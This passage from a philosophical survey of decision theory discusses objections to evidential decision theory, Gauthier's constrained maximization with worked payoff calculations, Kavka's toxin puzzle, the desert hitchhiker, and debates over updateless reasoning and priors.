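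Their main case has no later choice to prevent. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. He goes through two rounds in a cell. In each, a light flashes red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if heads, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds. John now sees red, and he is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees it.

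If John doesn't pay, he should think the chance of torture is 0.9. If he does pay, his own earlier payment may have produced the red light, so the light is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that the chance of torture is then about 0.867, in a variant where one round's light is bright and the other's is dim. An EDT agent that thinks torture is as bad as losing $1,000,000 would pay up to about $33,000 for this difference. But paying doesn't affect the coin, and payers are tortured exactly as often as non-payers.

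Evidentialists often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Isaacs and Levinstein put the same question to evidentialists, because in this case the people who follow EDT end up with less money and no compensating benefit. They also argue that the tickle defence doesn't help. The relevant evidence comes from what John actually does, so knowing his desires beforehand doesn't screen it off.

One evidentialist reply is that EDT isn't "ostrich-like" in Ahmed's sense. He reserves the term for theories that tell people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful, and EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this but say that John is still wasting his dollar. An evidentialist could also require that an act be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to an agent who has settled on it. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that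 this would plausibly change EDT's advice, but object that the requirement sometimes rules out every available act.

A third way out is halving, where John treats "I see red" as telling him only that he sees red at least once. If the two red lights look identical, the chance of torture is then 0.495/0.59 = 0.84 whether or not he pays, so he keeps the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein introduced the bright and dim lights to block this, because once the rounds look different, halving no longer makes the chance of torture the same in both cases.

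The criticism seems right about EDT as a rule for single acts. It doesn't apply to an EDT agent that chooses a policy, because before any light flashes the chance of torture is one half under either policy, and paying only adds a cost. Like XOR blackmail, the case is an objection to combining conditional probabilities with updating, but it doesn't show which of the two an evidentialist should give up.

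### People whose dispositions are partly visible

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) applies the idea of choosing a disposition to ordinary people, whom he calls translucent rather than transparent because they can read one another only some of the time. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with anyone she takes to be another constrained maximizer and defects against everyone else. A "straightforward maximizer" always does what benefits him most at the time, so he defects in a prisoner's dilemma.

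Let the payoffs be 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability q, in which case she cooperates and he defects.

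| Meeting | Constrained maximizer receives | Straightforward maximizer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained with constrained | 2/3 with probability p, otherwise 1/3 | – |
| Constrained with straightforward | 0 with probability q, otherwise 1/3 | 1 with probability q, otherwise 1/3 |
| Straightforward with straightforward | – | 1/3 |

Being a constrained maximizer is therefore worth

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3,

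and being a straightforward maximizer is worth

1/3 + 2rq/3.

Constraint is better when rp > (1 + r)q, or

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If only one person in ten is, it must be more than eleven times as likely. Even if almost everyone is, it must be more than twice as likely.

These figures are hard to reach. Suppose that each person judges others correctly with probability R and that the two judgments in a meeting are independent, so that p = R² and q = 1 − R. If half the population is constrained, R must exceed about 0.79 for constraint to be advantageous. The prisoner's dilemma experiments with strangers are consistent with, at best, a hit rate of about 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40. That makes p = 0.36 and q = 0.40, so among people who judge no better than this, constraint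 is not advantageous however common it is.

Gauthier's reasoning resembles UDT's in two ways. First, he evaluates a general disposition by its results and then expects the agent to act on it, even when defecting would now bring more. Second, he cares how differently others treat the two kinds of person, much as the gap between h and f matters in Newcomb's problem. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes Gauthier as choosing between two opposing arguments about transparent agents. Gauthier rejects the argument that a straightforward maximizer does at least as well whatever others do. He accepts the one that takes into account that others will treat a constrained maximizer differently. Two-boxers and one-boxers disagree about the prediction in a similar way.

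Gauthier's argument differs from UDT mainly in being causal. His agent adopts a disposition and benefits because other people then notice it. The argument therefore doesn't support adopting a disposition after everybody has formed an opinion, or one-boxing with the DNA predictor. A UDT agent doesn't need to have adopted a disposition earlier. Under logical UDT, two agents that know they share a decision procedure can also cooperate without any sign of each other's character, whereas Gauthier's agents must recognize each other first.

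Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier doesn't explain how people come to internalize the disposition to constrained maximization. The calculation shows when it would be good to be a constrained maximizer, but someone persuaded by it may still be a straightforward maximizer.

### Resolving to pay

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a person who has an excellent reason to form an intention but seems unable to form it. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you are then free not to drink.

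By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. You can foresee this tonight, so you can't intend to drink. You also can't form the intention while planning to change your mind later, because if you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. Repeating "I will drink it" doesn't create the intention either, and the contract forbids hiring a hitman to enforce the plan or a hypnotist to implant it.

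In Kavka's view, intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. If they were commands people gave themselves, the money would be easy to earn. But a person can't intend whatever it would be useful to intend, just as they can't believe whatever it would be useful to believe.

An agent that follows UDT can earn the $1,000,000 in Kavka's toxin puzzle. It adopts the policy of drinking the toxin because $1,000,000 outweighs a day's illness. It will follow that policy when the time comes, so it can intend to drink. A person can do the same only if the policy they adopt tonight will still seem tomorrow afternoon to be a reason to drink. Someone who accepts updateless reasoning tonight but expects to find it unconvincing with the vial in their hand is in the position Kavka describes.

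The hitchhiker's resolution in the desert has the same weakness. Suppose that he would follow through with probability k, and that the driver's forecast tracks what he will eventually do. At the ordinary rates of belief, resolving to pay is worth about k × $87,000. If k is 0.5, the resolution is still better than none, but it is worth only half as much as one he would certainly keep.

If the driver can detect only whether a hitchhiker is sincere at the time, one who sincerely resolves to pay and then unexpectedly backs out is as likely to get a lift as one who pays, and he saves the $1,000. He can't plan this, for the reason Kavka gives. The gain is also small at these stakes, since he gets a lift 61.3% of the time and his unreliability therefore saves him $613 on average.

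Wapner (2024) replaces Kavka's scanner with a fallible lie detector. Wapner estimates that current detectors are 70 to 80 percent accurate for both true and false statements, but warns that accuracy is hard to measure. At 75 percent for each, someone who truly intends to drink the toxin receives $750,000 on average, and someone who only claims to intend it receives $250,000. It is then better to be someone who would drink if the illness is no worse than losing $500,000. If ordinary listeners replace the machine, that threshold falls to about $88,000.

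Some philosophers deny that the choice comes after the prediction in the way these cases suggest. Viger and colleagues argue that a final choice is the end of a process that began before the prediction. Neal gives them and Spohn the same answer, that people can reconsider, and the hitchhiker is in trouble because he may do so.

### Rational, or only useful to have been disposed to

Almost everybody agrees that it is useful for the hitchhiker to be disposed to pay the driver, but they disagree about whether paying is rational once he is in the city. On one view, he is lucky to have the disposition, even though it now makes him act irrationally. On the other, paying is rational because the disposition is advantageous.

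Greene defends the second view. He treats decision theory as a kind of experimental science, with thought experiments in place of trials, and an experimenter has to choose what to vary. If we vary the act and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. If we vary the decision theory people use and let the predictor respond to it, people whose theory recommends one box end up richer, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. In the smoking lesion, by contrast, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion, so Greene's test favours smoking.

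A common defence of two-boxing is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene answers that the predictor rewards people for being expected to take one box, whatever their reasons. By contrast, a demon who killed everybody using CDT would provide no evidence against the theory. Greene compares treating those deaths as evidence to poisoning the patients who receive a flu treatment and then concluding that the treatment doesn't work.

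His argument shows that the two sides are evaluating different things, but it doesn't force anyone to evaluate theories. He partly concedes this when he traces the dispute to the choice of what to vary. He finds it odd that being rational could put one person at a disadvantage to another with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. A causalist can reply that a predictor who treats the two people differently has given them different luck.

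Greene reports that Gauthier later took a middle position, holding in 1993 that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed to it. The hitchhiker passes this test because he would probably have died without the plan, and so does somebody who leaves $1,000 in front of a full box. An agent that hands over $100 after tails fails, because it is poorer than if it had never had the policy. An agent that refuses a blackmailer who threatened it by mistake also fails, because it would do better to give in. Greene objects that the theory therefore does badly with threats.

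Another proposal is to keep the causal or evidential definition of "rational". Under this proposal, people who know they may face predictors have a reason to commit now, in general terms, to doing whatever it would have been best to be committed to. Updateless advice then describes what they must do to keep that commitment. On this reading, an agent that takes the box with the visible bomb has been terribly unlucky and is keeping its word, and one can accept this without claiming that the act is best given what the agent knows.

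This makes the advice easier to understand, and it fits the way people talk about promises. But a real commitment is made at a particular time, so it gives a causalist no reason to take one box if the predictor did her work before then, as with the DNA reading. Defenders of this approach answer that hardly anyone has been predicting people in such detail before they commit. Whether a person could keep such a commitment if it meant dying is also an empirical question.

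### What the earlier self knew

The value of keeping to an earlier policy depends on how accurate the beliefs behind it were. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that an updateless agent still has to decide which information its future acts may depend on, and must do so using a prior that may be badly wrong.

His example is counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi in place of the coin. Before calculating the digit, the agent's best choice is to commit to paying, which is worth $450 at his stakes of $100 and $1,000. He says that any prediction better than chance is enough, but at those stakes the gap must exceed 0.1. An agent that learns the digit and acts on it loses this advantage, but one that refuses ever to act on it can't use the digit for anything else. The agent can't learn everything and then choose what to use, because that choice would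 depend on everything it had learned.

A bad prior can be costly in Chicken. Suppose a driver wins $10 by going straight while the other swerves, gets nothing by swerving, and loses $100 in a crash. Committing to go straight is better than swerving if the other driver will give way with probability above 0.91. Two drivers who each put that probability at 0.95 both commit, each expecting to gain $4.50, and both lose $100. Each has followed the best policy by their own prior. If either had waited to learn what the other was doing, they would have avoided the crash, but the one who waited would have given up any chance of the $10.

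In the comments, Yudkowsky objects that updateless agents don't fear information, because they can learn whatever they like and still respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, and says his point is about which responses the earlier self should want. Agents with different priors will want different responses and may clash. Demski's proposal to choose a policy before computing a prediction faces the same problem of how much to learn before choosing.

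Another commenter proposes that the agent update on what it calculates but not on what it observes. The commenter accepts that such an agent loses money in the pi version, but thinks such cases are rare. Soto doubts that the distinction between observation and calculation is sharp, and expects that some other agents would gain by not respecting it.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai suggests a different test, namely whether an agent that could rewrite its own decision theory would keep it. An EDT agent that expects to meet transparent boxes would not, since it would pay $499,250 to behave differently. A UDT agent would keep its theory as long as it judged by the same prior. Another commenter asks why wanting to bind oneself should count against a theory. An EDT agent that foresees its later choices and plans around them is consistent, and it can buy a commitment when one is for sale. The objection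 to EDT is stronger in the hitchhiker's case, because the hitchhiker has nothing to post as a bond.
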